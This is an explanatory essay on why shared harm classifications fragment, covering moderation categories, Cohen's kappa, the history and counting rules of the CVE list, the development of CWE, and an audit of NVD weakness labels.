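# Why shared classifications of harm fragment: software flaws, online content and frontier AI

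## What a harm taxonomy does and what counts as failure

A harm taxonomy is a shared scheme for naming, sorting, ranking or forbidding harmful things. Security engineers have them for software flaws, social networks for the posts they take down, and AI companies for the requests their models should refuse and the dangerous abilities they test for. A numbered list of software bugs and a company's rulebook on harassment both fit this broad definition, and many people, most of whom will never meet, have to apply each of them consistently.

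Getting organisations to share a classification has proved harder than drawing one up. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) complained that nobody could combine or compare much of the security information then available, because each organisation tended to use its own terms. *A taxonomy of cyber risk taxonomies* (Rabitti, Khorrami Chokami and colleagues, 2024) still found "a plethora of taxonomies, often incongruent with one another".

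### Four jobs and one hostile post

Suppose someone on a social network replies to a stranger: "I hate you! You are so stupid." The network can do four things with this reply, and a harm taxonomy may help with any or all of them.

A harm taxonomy can give each case an identifier, a unique label that carries no judgement. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that restricts a post must file a "statement of reasons" in a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the database's technical manual, requires the platform to attach its own unique code to each statement, and the database then adds another. These codes identify the decision about the post, not the post itself. People who disagree about a case can use its code to check that they are discussing the same one.

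It can also put the reply into a category. The EU database has 16, and the platform must choose one as the main category. This reply could fall under "cyber violence", "illegal or harmful speech" or the catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

A severity score is different again, and the EU record has no field for one. Microsoft uses four grades in a filter that screens text for companies building on AI models: safe, low, medium and high. Its documentation gives the hostile sentence above as an example of "low" in the hate category. But its description of "medium" begins with insults and bullying aimed at individuals or groups, so a careful reader could defend either grade.

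The last part is the decision rule, which attaches an action to a category or a score. Microsoft lets the customer set a threshold for each category. Our reply passes if the threshold is medium and triggers the filter if it is low. In *Abuse and Harassment* (2024), the social network X treats severity as one factor in the penalty, along with whether the post targets someone and whether the author has broken rules before. Penalties range from showing the post to fewer people to suspending accounts that exist to harass. X's *Our range of enforcement options* reserves compulsory removal for violations that are "severe enough", so applying the decision rule requires a judgement of severity.

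These jobs are easy to confuse. Microsoft's documentation calls the low threshold the "least restrictive" setting, although it flags the most content. The writer seems to have confused the grade of the text with the strictness of the rule. The confusion matters more when institutions disagree. Two networks may agree that the reply is a mild insult and still disagree about removing it. Redrafting the categories won't settle that dispute, because it is about the decision rule.

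### Who needs a shared scheme

As early as 1994, in the software security paper *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues gathered 50 documented flaws from scattered publications because they thought an organised record would help people who design, write, run and use programs. Howard and Longstaff wrote that a common language would make it possible to gather, exchange and compare information.

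Insurers also need counts, because they can price a policy against cyberattacks only if they know how often each kind of loss occurs and how much it costs. Data on losses are scarce. Rabitti and colleagues explain that a scheme with fewer categories suits insurers because it leaves more observations in each, while a government that monitors threats may want much finer detail. If staff label events inconsistently, an insurer's estimates combine different kinds of loss and it may charge the wrong premium.

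A shared taxonomy helps regulators compare online platforms. According to the European Commission, the formats and categories of platforms' transparency reports used to vary widely. The Commission has since imposed common machine-readable templates, and the first harmonised reports came out in February 2026. Users gain legal clarity, since it is hard to contest a removal without knowing which rule the platform applied. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement of reasons as a tool for understanding a moderation decision and, if need be, challenging it.

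AI developers need to know which harms to test for, and regulators need to know whether two companies that report "low risk" mean the same thing. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), many general AI taxonomies grew out of labelling the entries in databases of AI incidents. Without common labels, nobody can combine the counts from two such databases or tell whether a kind of incident is becoming more frequent.

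### Tests of success

Writers on taxonomy have long listed the qualities a good scheme should have. Howard and Longstaff asked that categories be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Rabitti and colleagues want a scheme to be complete, mutually exclusive, clear and "fragmentable", meaning that users can split a class as they learn more. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) reuses a consolidated list of seven attributes. Six tests matter most for schemes that many institutions have to share.

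Coverage is the share of relevant items that fit somewhere in the scheme. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) reports a completeness of 0.99, which means that nearly every label in the datasets it examined had at least one matching class. This figure depends on how complete the datasets are, since a kind of abuse that no earlier researcher labelled cannot lower it. Full coverage is also easy to achieve, because any scheme can reach 100 per cent by adding a category called "other".

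A good scheme should also have one clear place for each item. Microsoft lists bullying under hate, violence and self-harm. In a taxonomy of operational risks discussed by Rabitti and colleagues, an employee clicking on a link in a fraudulent email counts as both an "external event" and an "action of people". Both labels are correct, so anyone who counts events by category must either count this one twice or choose a category without a rule from the scheme.

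Inter-rater agreement is how often people who apply the same scheme to the same item choose the same label, and only an experiment with raters can measure it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) presents 66 types of harm, designed to be mutually exclusive and mapped to more than 1,500 AI incidents. The taxonomy was also tested against harms imagined in 16 works of science fiction. This is good evidence of coverage, but it doesn't show whether two people working independently would assign the same incident to the same type.

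Mappings are tables that translate the categories of one scheme into those of another. If they work, having several schemes does little harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares a taxonomy of AI risks drawn from Reddit discussions with an established one from MIT. MIT's "overreliance and unsafe use" corresponds to two Reddit-derived categories, its "competitive dynamics" only partly matches one about misleading claims and vendor hype, and its "AI welfare and rights" matches none. A count made under one of these schemes therefore will not convert cleanly into the other.

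Adoption, meaning use by people other than the inventors, depends partly on matters that have little to do with logic. Howard and Longstaff thought that a carefully built list of attack types, drawn from real cases, could meet their first four criteria and still not be widely accepted, because its categories were unintuitive and had no visible structure. Format also matters. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* reports that most AI risk taxonomies have been published as research papers, not in the linked-data formats that would let software connect one source to another.

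The sixth test is whether old records stay usable when a scheme is revised, as it must be because harms change. The European Commission revised its database on 1 July 2025, kept the earlier records under the old labels and published a table matching old labels to new ones. But the old keyword "disinformation" became a broader one that also covers misinformation and foreign interference, and the old category "pornography or sexualized content" has no successor among the current 16. A researcher who wants continuous figures across that date must make some judgement calls.

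No scheme is likely to do well on all six tests, and some of them conflict. Adding categories improves coverage but gives raters more boundaries to disagree about. Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short somewhere, since any taxonomy only approximates reality. Rabitti and colleagues add that a scheme can lack a property and still be fit for its purpose. An insurer, for instance, needs a scheme to cover only the events in its policies. Evaluators therefore have to settle the purpose before they judge the scheme. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier work on evaluation, and observes that nearly all existing instruments work by inspecting the categories and the links between them. Inspection can find overlapping categories, but it cannot show how a tired moderator will apply them.

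### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters them. If nearly all posts are harmless, two moderators who wave everything through without reading will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

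A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and negative values are possible. Take two moderators who each label the same 100 posts:

| | Second: hateful | Second: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: hateful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First: acceptable | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 posts, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each moderator kept the same overall rate of flagging but assigned labels at random. Both would then label 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the posts "hateful" and 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 "acceptable", for a total of 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57.

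On a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, 0.57 falls in the "moderate" range (0.41 to 0.60), but they offered no evidence for their cut-off points. The overlap in flagged posts may be more informative. Of the 30 posts that at least one moderator flagged, both flagged only 15, so whether a borderline post is flagged depends largely on which moderator reviews it.

Kappa also depends on how rare harmful items are. If the two moderators still disagree on 15 posts, but agree on flagging only 2 and accepting 83, raw agreement is still 85 per cent while kappa drops to about 0.13. Ranking schemes by kappa is therefore risky when the scores come from collections with very different shares of harmful items. Researchers have variants for other situations. Weighted kappa treats a gap between "low" and "high" as worse than one between "low" and "medium", and Krippendorff's alpha can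 handle any number of raters and missing labels. None of these statistics measures correctness, since two moderators with the same mistaken training can reach a kappa of 1.

### Fragmentation, unreliability and abandonment

People who say that a harm taxonomy has failed may mean any of three things.

Fragmentation means that one field has many classification schemes. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from a US research institute, has 26 entries for general-purpose AI models alone. Self-harm is a top-level category in the scheme behind OpenAI's moderation filter. Meta put it under "hateful and harmful activities", beside defamation, in its safety checks for the Llama 2 model, and a third scheme in the catalogue includes it in "abuse, violence and threat". Categories like these can be mapped onto each other, but mapping is harder when schemes divide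 the field on different principles. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) contrasts a DeepMind taxonomy, which has six groups of risk such as misinformation and malicious use, with an older one that sorts risks by cause: whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The risks in each DeepMind group could fall under several combinations of these causes.

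Fragmentation is sometimes justified. Rabitti and colleagues distinguish taxonomies of attack methods, which help a company build defences, from taxonomies of losses, which help it limit and insure against damage. Merging the two would probably serve both purposes worse. Fragmentation becomes a failure when people need to compare or pool records from different taxonomies and cannot.

A classification scheme is unreliable when people use the same labels to mean different things. A law can impose a common form without fixing this. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight large platforms after the EU harmonised transparency reporting and found problems of consistency and completeness in the data of all eight. Unreliability is harder to notice than fragmentation because the resulting tables look comparable.

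A scheme is abandoned when people stop using it or when its custodian, the body responsible for it, stops maintaining it. Replacing a scheme with a new version doesn't count as abandonment, as long as users can still read the old records and carry them over to the new version.

A scheme can fail in one of these ways and be sound in the others. Moderators trained in one office might reach high agreement (a kappa of 0.9) with a rulebook that no other company adopts. The CVE list, a public register that gives each disclosed software flaw an identifier, has the opposite problem. It has been in general use since 1999, but people are inconsistent in how they apply the categories and severity scores, such as CVSS scores, attached to its entries.

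For that reason, the common claim that harm taxonomies keep failing is open to dispute. Some of the evidence for it also comes from people proposing new taxonomies, who have a motive to dwell on the defects of the old ones. Howard and Longstaff, for example, went through their predecessors' faults before presenting their own scheme. The claim needs testing separately for identifiers, categories, severity scores and decision rules, because success with one is weak evidence of success with another.

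## Naming single flaws: how the CVE list won adoption

In the 1990s, a company could buy several tools for finding security holes in its network, each with its own database and names for flaws. One flaw, known since 1991, let attackers into NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, if they guessed the "handles" that stand for files. The security vendor ISS listed it as "nfs-guess", while a rival product, CyberCop Scanner, listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT, a US response centre for computer emergencies, covered it with other flaws in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Only someone who read the descriptions closely could tell that all three concerned the same flaw.

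A flaw in phf, a phone-book program for web servers, had even more names. Jackson reported ten in *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats*. In *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, Martin, Christey and Baker listed the names used by a dozen organisations, from "http_escshellcmd" to "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". These organisations can now all call the flaw CVE-1999-0067.

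### A list that links databases

Mann and Christey (1999) proposed a common list in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*. Both worked at MITRE, a non-profit that gives technical support to the US government, and were trying to combine the output of MITRE's own security tools.

They described four roadblocks. First, the databases used different names for flaws, so analysts had to match entries by reading descriptions that were often vague or very long. Second, the databases had different numbers of entries. For NFS, CyberCop ran 13 checks and its documentation cited the same six CERT advisories for each, while a search of the ISS database produced 20 entries and a search of another database produced four. Nobody could work out from these figures how many NFS flaws existed. Third, the databases reflected different ideas of what a flaw is. An intrusion detector stores attack signatures,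 a scanner stores the probe that finds the hole, and a company wants to know the risk to its own machines. Fourth, linking the databases required a large number of translations between them.

Translating directly between every pair of n databases requires maintaining n(n − 1)/2 mappings. With a common list, each database needs only one link to the list, so n links are enough. For 20 databases, that means 20 links instead of 190 mappings. Adding another database would require one new link instead of 20 new mappings.

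Translating through a third list saves work but can lose precision. Mann and Christey expected that entries would rarely correspond one to one, so they allowed an entry to equal another, include it among other things, or merely overlap with it. If a CyberCop check and an ISS entry both equal the same item on the list, they equal each other, but if they only overlap with that item, they may have nothing in common.

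This is one reason to keep the whole list at a single level of detail. The list's designers chose a level narrower than "buffer overflow", an error in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than that memory can hold, but broader than each individual fault in each piece of software. They observed that existing tools already worked at roughly the same level, and proposed to copy it rather than derive one from a theory.

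Mann and Christey also had a historical argument for listing flaws before classifying them. Lavoisier and his colleagues drew up a list of 33 chemical elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his periodic table. They argued that plain lists let chemists exchange the information Mendeleev later used to build his system, and that computer security was at Lavoisier's stage. The comparison is suggestive but slightly too generous to computer security. A substance is gold no matter who owns it, but one company may regard an open network service as a serious hole while another may need it for its business.

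Mann and Christey therefore wanted the list to link databases "and nothing more". Each entry would have a unique name and a description just long enough to tell it apart from the others. In their own work, they had tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected, but gave up on precision because they could neither test every version nor keep track of what their own machines were running. If colleagues in one company could not settle that field, a whole industry was unlikely to, and every further field would have given people something else to disagree about.

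### From draft to launch

By 28 April 1999 MITRE had compiled a draft list of 663 flaws from scanners, an intrusion detector, a public database and a well-known hacker site. The list was immediately useful for comparing the coverage of security tools and advisories, which buyers had found very hard to do before. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) reported that one security tool covered 30 per cent of the list and another 41 per cent, while CERT's advisories covered 14 per cent.

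MITRE then set up an editorial board of tool vendors, academics and other specialists to check and vote on the entries. Within days of their first meeting in May, members were debating by email what kind of thing they were making. One message read "enumeration != taxonomy", programmers' notation for "a list is not a classification". Craig Ozancin of the vendor AXENT accepted this but wondered whether the two had something in common. Gene Spafford of Purdue University replied that nobody had yet identified the underlying structures that an unambiguous taxonomy would need, and that a list was about the best they could hope for. In *The nomenclature process in other fields*, a member signing as mike (1999) agreed that a taxonomy was "more than we want to do", but added that the names still had to separate similar flaws.

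CVE went public in September 1999 with 321 entries, fewer than half of the draft. Some vendors were unimpressed, including two with people on the editorial board. Marcus Ranum of Network Flight Recorder thought the list too basic. He expected to leave his product's alerts unchanged unless customers demanded otherwise, because his team would first have had to add more than 500 items to the list. Doty (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, complained on behalf of ISS that users could not search the list for groups of flaws, such as all high-risk flaws affecting one operating system. But Doty also called a common tag "a pretty decent win", and ISS was already making its scanner searchable by CVE name.

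The title of that email thread included the word "taxonomy", but a participant named Anton Aylward suggested "concordance" as a better word for CVE. A concordance shows where the same words occur in different translations of the Bible, and he thought CVE did much the same for databases. Shostack (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, adopted the term with delight.

### Who issues the numbers

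For its first 17 years MITRE assigned nearly all the identifiers itself. As companies used more software and researchers found more flaws, it fell behind. In October 2016 the programme changed to a federated model, in which CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), mostly software makers, publish records for flaws within an agreed scope. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) gives these figures:

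| Year | CNAs | Records published | Share from CNAs other than those of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24 | 6,457 | 0% |
| 2017 | 78 | 14,644 | 50% |
| 2020 | 144 | 18,364 | 58% |
| 2023 | 354 | 28,961 | 79% |
| 2024, to September | 408 | 28,392 | 84% |

The starting point is uncertain, since the same report elsewhere counts 45 CNAs in 2016, but the number has clearly grown. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the programme, counted more than 460 in September 2025, and ENISA, its EU counterpart, counted 510 from 42 countries in May 2026. Symfony (2026), a project that makes free software for building websites, recently joined them and now assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own code.

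When a researcher publishes a flaw in a company's product, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most fitting scope, often the company itself, the first chance to assign an identifier. If that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a "Root", an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must judge whether the flaw is real. If the Root decides it is, it has another 72 hours to get a different CNA to assign the identifier, typically a "CNA of last resort" such as MITRE.

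Federation gives the work to the people who know the code best, but it also gives a company the first say on whether its own product is defective, which is a conflict of interest. The 72-hour limit is one safeguard, and anyone who disagrees with a CNA's decision can open a formal dispute.

### One flaw or several

Giving every flaw one number requires rules for deciding what counts as one flaw. By early 2001 MITRE had settled on rules that relied on the type of error. For example, suppose a researcher found two buffer overflows and a flaw that let outsiders read files in forbidden folders, all in the same versions of a program. An analyst would have given the two overflows a single identifier, because they were the same type of error, and the file-reading flaw another.

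So the CVE list depended on classification, which it was supposed to do without. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper for the US Department of Homeland Security, explains why this caused trouble. People defined types by cause, impact or method of attack, the field had never agreed on one approach, and identifying a flaw's exact type took a lot of research. HSSEDI proposed asking whether a programmer could fix each flaw independently of the others, and expected this to cut processing time by about 10 per cent.

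The current rules use that test. If a programmer can repair each of the three flaws separately, they should now get three identifiers instead of two. A CNA that isn't sure whether two flaws are independent should assign one identifier. Products that contain the same faulty code share an identifier, but if the CNA can't tell whether the code is the same, each product should get its own. A long-run chart of CVE identifiers therefore mixes different units, and part of any rise may come from how flaws are counted.

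How to count flaws is still in dispute. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a discussion on 2 September about CNAs that put several distinct flaws under one identifier. This defeats the purpose of the list, since two people can cite the same identifier and mean different flaws. The rules, which had taken effect eight days earlier, state that CNAs "SHOULD" separate such flaws. The board planned to change this to "MUST", review known bundled records, and draw up penalties that could end in removal from the programme.

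### What gets no number

CVE covers publicly disclosed flaws. If a company fixes a flaw without mentioning it, the flaw may never appear on the list, and a CNA must reject an identifier it has assigned if nobody makes the flaw public. CNAs are not allowed to assign identifiers to software that is deliberately insecure for teaching, or to treat the end of support for a product as a flaw in itself. The list also excludes viruses and other malicious programs. Martin and colleagues wrote that users often asked for standard virus names, but MITRE preferred to leave those to the antivirus industry.

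Some of the criteria for receiving a CVE number have changed. In 2016, a flaw that only the vendor could fix, such as one in an online service, did not qualify because customers had no action to take. Today, CNAs may not refuse a number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI, and they attach a special tag to records that concern only hosted services.

Other boundaries require judgement. A behaviour counts as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy, which may be unwritten. HSSEDI estimated that about 15 per cent of the identifiers MITRE assigned required investigating what the product was meant to allow. Insecure factory settings are especially contentious. When a CNA can't reach a clear decision, the rules favour assigning a number anyway, so that people can discuss the issue under a common name. An identifier therefore doesn't guarantee that a flaw is real,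 and some records are tagged "disputed".

### Why it spread

The simplest explanation of CVE's success is that people could agree on the list because it left out what they disagreed about. Baker and colleagues, who helped build it, named the narrow scope as a main reason for their steady progress, though they admitted that it "drastically reduces the direct utility" of the list. Because they were writing before the launch, they could explain how about two dozen experts agreed on the list, but not why thousands of other people would later use it.

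The history of the counting rules is better evidence, because the builders kept only one piece of classification, the type of flaw, and it slowed the work. But this shows only that classification was a burden on those who ran the list, not that it would have deterred users.

Several US agencies also paid for CVE in its early years, and the Department of Homeland Security has sponsored it since 2003. That dependence caused alarm in 2025, when the contract nearly lapsed. Mann and Christey had noted that ISS owned one of the most complete databases but kept it under copyright. MITRE could give its list away and had no rival product to sell. Government funding and MITRE's position help explain why a free and neutral list existed, but not why vendors put its numbers into their products.

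Vendors had their own reasons to take part. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE copies of their databases, about 8,400 entries in all. MITRE normally sent contributors a table linking their entries to CVE numbers, which saved them work, and a list of flaws they had missed. According to Martin and colleagues, MITRE also limited CVE's role to avoid competing with commercial databases, which was one reason it refused requests to add risk levels and repair information. Vendor participation is therefore consistent with the "bare list" explanation, because a fuller list would have threatened the companies whose help CVE needed.

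Customers supplied some of the pressure that Ranum had been waiting for. Trade magazines began to treat CVE support as a desirable feature in product reviews, and the US standards agency NIST drafted a recommendation that federal agencies use compatible products where possible. In October 1999, makers had declared 15 products compatible or on the way to it. The total rose to 30 six months later, more than 50 by July 2001 and 81 by May 2002. NIST's draft did not go out for comment until February 2002, so it can't have caused most of this growth, although companies that sold to the government may have anticipated it. The figures also include statements of intent, which MITRE had not yet begun to verify formally.

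Most likely, leaving out classification made quick agreement possible, and vendors and their customers then spread the list because it saved them work. With only one case, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. A classification with the same funding and board might also have spread, but the board did not think it could produce one.

Classification has since returned to CVE records. In 1999 a record had only an identifier, a brief description and a reference. A CNA must now also state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably with a category from CWE, a catalogue of the kinds of error behind software flaws. The number of CNAs kept growing as the records became more elaborate, so continued growth evidently didn't require bare records. It helps that the identifier doesn't depend on the category. A CNA that cannot yet determine the type may publish the record without it and add the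 type later, and everyone can use the same number in the meantime.

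## Sorting flaws into kinds: from the 1970s studies to CWE

When a CVE Numbering Authority adds a CWE category to a record, it decides what kind of mistake lies behind a security flaw, a job researchers took up in the 1970s. To learn from thousands of flaws, a software company needs to know which mistakes its programmers keep making, and a code scanner's maker needs to know which mistakes to look for.

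### Three early schemes and their critics

Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California ran one of the first such projects, Research in Secured Operating Systems (RISOS). Its 1976 report sorted flaws in operating systems into seven classes. Some were fairly precise, such as failing to check all the values that a user passes to the system, but "exploitable logic error" could cover almost any flaw.

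Researchers on the Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California, which reported in 1978, wanted to make finding flaws less dependent on experts. They collected more than 100 known flaws and looked for patterns that other people, and eventually programs, could search for in other systems. Taimur Aslam's 1995 master's thesis at Purdue University classified flaws in the Unix operating system. It included a series of questions for choosing a flaw's class, which the two older schemes lacked. The thesis supervisor, Gene Spafford, later voiced doubts on the CVE board about taxonomies.

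Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, held all three schemes to a strict standard. They treated a taxonomy as a sequence of decision procedures, a series of questions whose answers lead each flaw to exactly one place. Their model was biology, where two animals of the same species always belong to the same groups, from kingdom down to genus. If flaws could be classified this way, anyone could count how many belonged to a larger class and see where prevention would do the most good.

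### One flaw in xterm, five classes

One of their two test cases was a flaw in xterm, a program that displays a text terminal in a window on Unix systems. On many systems xterm ran with full administrator rights, so it could write to any file. It could also record a session in a log file chosen by the user. To stop users from overwriting files that weren't theirs, xterm first checked whether the user had permission to write to the chosen file. The attack exploited the short gap after this check:

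1. The attacker asks xterm to log to a file called X, which the attacker owns. xterm checks the permission and finds nothing wrong.
2. Before xterm opens the file, the attacker deletes X and makes the name X point to the system's password file.
3. xterm opens X and adds the log to the password file. By typing the right text, the attacker can create an account with full administrator rights.

Nobody disputes what happened here. But Bishop and Bailey could put the flaw into five different classes of the Protection Analysis scheme:

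| Point of view | Level of abstraction | What went wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| xterm | Code | The file behind the name changed between the check and the opening | Improper change |
| Attacker's program | Code | It could delete the link between the name and the file | Improper deallocation or deletion |
| Operating system | Code | Checking and opening should have been a single, uninterruptible step | Improper indivisibility |
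| Operating system | Higher | One program was reading a directory while another was writing to it | Improper sequencing |
| System as a whole | Design | The attacker's program should not have been able to alter the directory | Improper choice of initial protection domain |

All five answers are correct. More training or a longer description of the flaw wouldn't help a rater choose between them, because the scheme includes no instruction about whose failure to classify or how closely to look. Aslam's questions did not solve the problem either. From xterm's side, they classified the flaw as an error in validating access rights; from the attacker's side, as a file installed with the wrong permissions; and from the operating system's side, as a failure to keep operations in order.

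Two flaws chosen by critics are enough to prove that a scheme doesn't guarantee a unique place for every flaw, but not to show how often raters would disagree in practice. Raters could also easily resolve the ambiguity in the example by agreeing on a point of view and a level. If everyone took xterm's point of view and looked at the code, they would choose "improper change" every time. CWE, the largest classification of software flaws in use today, relies on a convention of this sort.

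### Merging the rivals

MITRE had been sorting flaws into rough groups since 1999 for its own work on the CVE list. According to MITRE's *History*, these groups were good enough for that purpose but too rough for companies that sell code-checking tools. In 2005 MITRE reworked them into PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, which arranged more than 1,500 real flaws under 290 types. As Mann and Christey had recommended in 1999, MITRE started from observed flaws, grouped similar ones and only then looked for a structure.

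By then several security companies had published their own taxonomies, such as "Seven Pernicious Kingdoms" and "19 Deadly Sins". With support from US government agencies, MITRE brought together people from companies, universities and government to merge these schemes with PLOVER. The first draft of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) came out of this work in March 2006, according to MITRE's slides for a security conference (2007). A "weakness" in CWE is a type of mistake, such as failing to check a password.

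The merger kept half a dozen schemes from competing, but it also brought their differences into a single tree. In *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views*, Christey (2008) acknowledged that many people had taken turns maintaining the early drafts and had classified things inconsistently. Some users could not find the right entry, and maintainers sometimes added entries that already existed elsewhere in the tree.

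Entry names could also mislead. "Often Misused: Authentication", an entry inherited from the "kingdoms" taxonomy, covered only one function, getlogin(), though its name sounds like a broad heading for login problems. Christey had seen people choose an entry by its name even when the description clearly ruled it out.

Christey also argued that flaws had been so hard to classify because many are chains of mistakes. For example, a programmer miscalculates a length, which causes the program to leave the end marker off a piece of text and later read or write memory it should not touch. CWE has an entry for each step in this chain, so two people who both read the code correctly will choose different entries if one labels the flaw by its origin and the other by its final effect. Even CWE's editors had created two entries for missing end markers and mistakenly filed one under calculation errors,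 which are a cause of missing end markers, not a broader category that includes them.

### Levels, views and permissions

CWE's present design has three devices for dealing with point of view and abstraction. It gives every weakness a level:

| Level | Example | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Improper control of a resource through its lifetime (CWE-664) | The most abstract kind of mistake |
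| Class | Improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer (CWE-119) | Usually independent of any language or technology |
| Base | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | Detailed enough to suggest ways to detect and prevent it |
| Variant | Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | Tied to a certain language, technology or type of resource |

If a program writes past the end of a buffer in the heap, a region of memory that programs use for temporary data, all four labels are true of it. In its *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, MITRE therefore tells people to use a base or variant whenever they can. It also tells them to label the root cause, not the consequence. For example, they should choose "missing authentication" over "gain privileges", which is what that mistake lets an attacker do.

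The catalogue also offers several "views", which arrange the same weaknesses for different readers. One groups about 400 weaknesses under headings familiar to software developers, and another groups the whole catalogue under ten pillars for researchers. View-1003 probably affects the most records. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds categories, severity scores and product lists to CVE entries, and its analysts normally choose the categories from this view. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* lists the view's contents for version 4.17 of CWE as 130 of the catalogue's 943 weaknesses, on two levels. MITRE deliberately left the view incomplete to make it easier to use.

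Each CWE entry has a notice stating whether people may use it to label real flaws. Most are "allowed", though some of these only after a careful look at the notes. "Discouraged" entries are mostly too vague, such as CWE-20, "improper input validation". "Prohibited" ones include the headings that CWE long called "categories", which collect weaknesses with something in common but are not weaknesses themselves. MITRE renamed these headings "groupings" in CWE 5.0 because so many people confused categories with classes. That version, announced in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) on 28 October, has 956 weaknesses.

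These devices make choices explicit, but the choices still change the statistics. MITRE publishes a yearly ranking of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, based on how common and how severe they are. Until 2024 it first converted every label to View-1003, moving any weakness missing from the view up to its nearest ancestor there, but it stopped doing this in 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives the example of CWE-269, "improper privilege management", which dropped off the list that year. It had 219 CVEs in the raw data but would have had 633, probably enough to stay on the list, if MITRE had moved all its more specific children up to it. Its drop therefore seems to reflect the change in counting rather than any improvement in how programmers manage privileges.

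A CNA's habits can have a similar effect. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a CNA that had many records and often chose a correct, specific weakness, then added its parent. The ranking counts every label, so MITRE had to remove the parents by hand.

### Auditing 15,556 labels

MITRE concedes in its guidance that root-cause labelling is "not done accurately at scale". A simple way to estimate the problem is to compare how two organisations label the same flaws. In *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities*, Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr (2024) compared labels from the NVD and the software company Red Hat. Where both had assigned a CWE label to a CVE, the labels differed in 44.3 per cent of cases. But this figure counts every difference as a disagreement, even when both labels are right. For one flaw, the NVD correctly chose "out-of-bounds write", while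 Red Hat chose the broader class that contains it, which was also correct.

In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to separate wrong labels from merely vague ones. They studied 15,556 CVEs in open-source software that were disclosed between 2017 and 2026 and had public fixes. A fix is good evidence of a flaw's root cause because it shows what the programmer had to change.

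Their auditing tool, CWEAgent, uses an AI language model to read the description, the security advisory and the code, and pick the best match from the 842 weaknesses that MITRE allows for labelling. The researchers based this step on MITRE's definitions and did not train the tool on NVD labels, since it would then have learned the habits it was supposed to check. If the tool and the NVD disagree, they use a language model from a different company to judge whether the evidence supports the NVD's label anyway.

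The tool chose the right label for 85 of the 100 CVEs in a test set, or 92 if defensible alternatives count. The real task was probably harder, because the test set excluded ambiguous cases. To be sure of the right answers, the researchers had included only flaws for which two of them agreed that the NVD's label was clearly correct. In a separate test, the second model made the right decision in 90 of 100 cases.

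For the full set, the results were:

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool and the NVD chose the same label | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The two labels overlapped, for example because one was broader | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The NVD's label was defensible from another angle | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicted the NVD's label | 564 | 3.63% |
| The NVD's label was right and the tool was wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

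By the audit's count, the NVD's label was right or defensible for about 96 per cent of the flaws, so the first row does not mean that half of its labels are wrong. Defensible alternatives made up 31.37 per cent, and the last row consists of the tool's mistakes. If the NVD had the most precise label in all of those last cases, its exact labels would make up 65 per cent of the total.

Some mismatches were also inevitable because the tool could choose only from allowed weaknesses, while 2,536 of the CVEs, about 16 per cent, had labels that MITRE discourages or prohibits. But the evidence contradicted these labels no more often than it did others.

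Two researchers then checked all 564 apparent errors by hand, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.87). They confirmed 434, or 2.8 per cent of the whole set, and cleared the other 130. The true share of errors may be somewhat higher, because the second model had missed 16 per cent of the wrong labels in testing.

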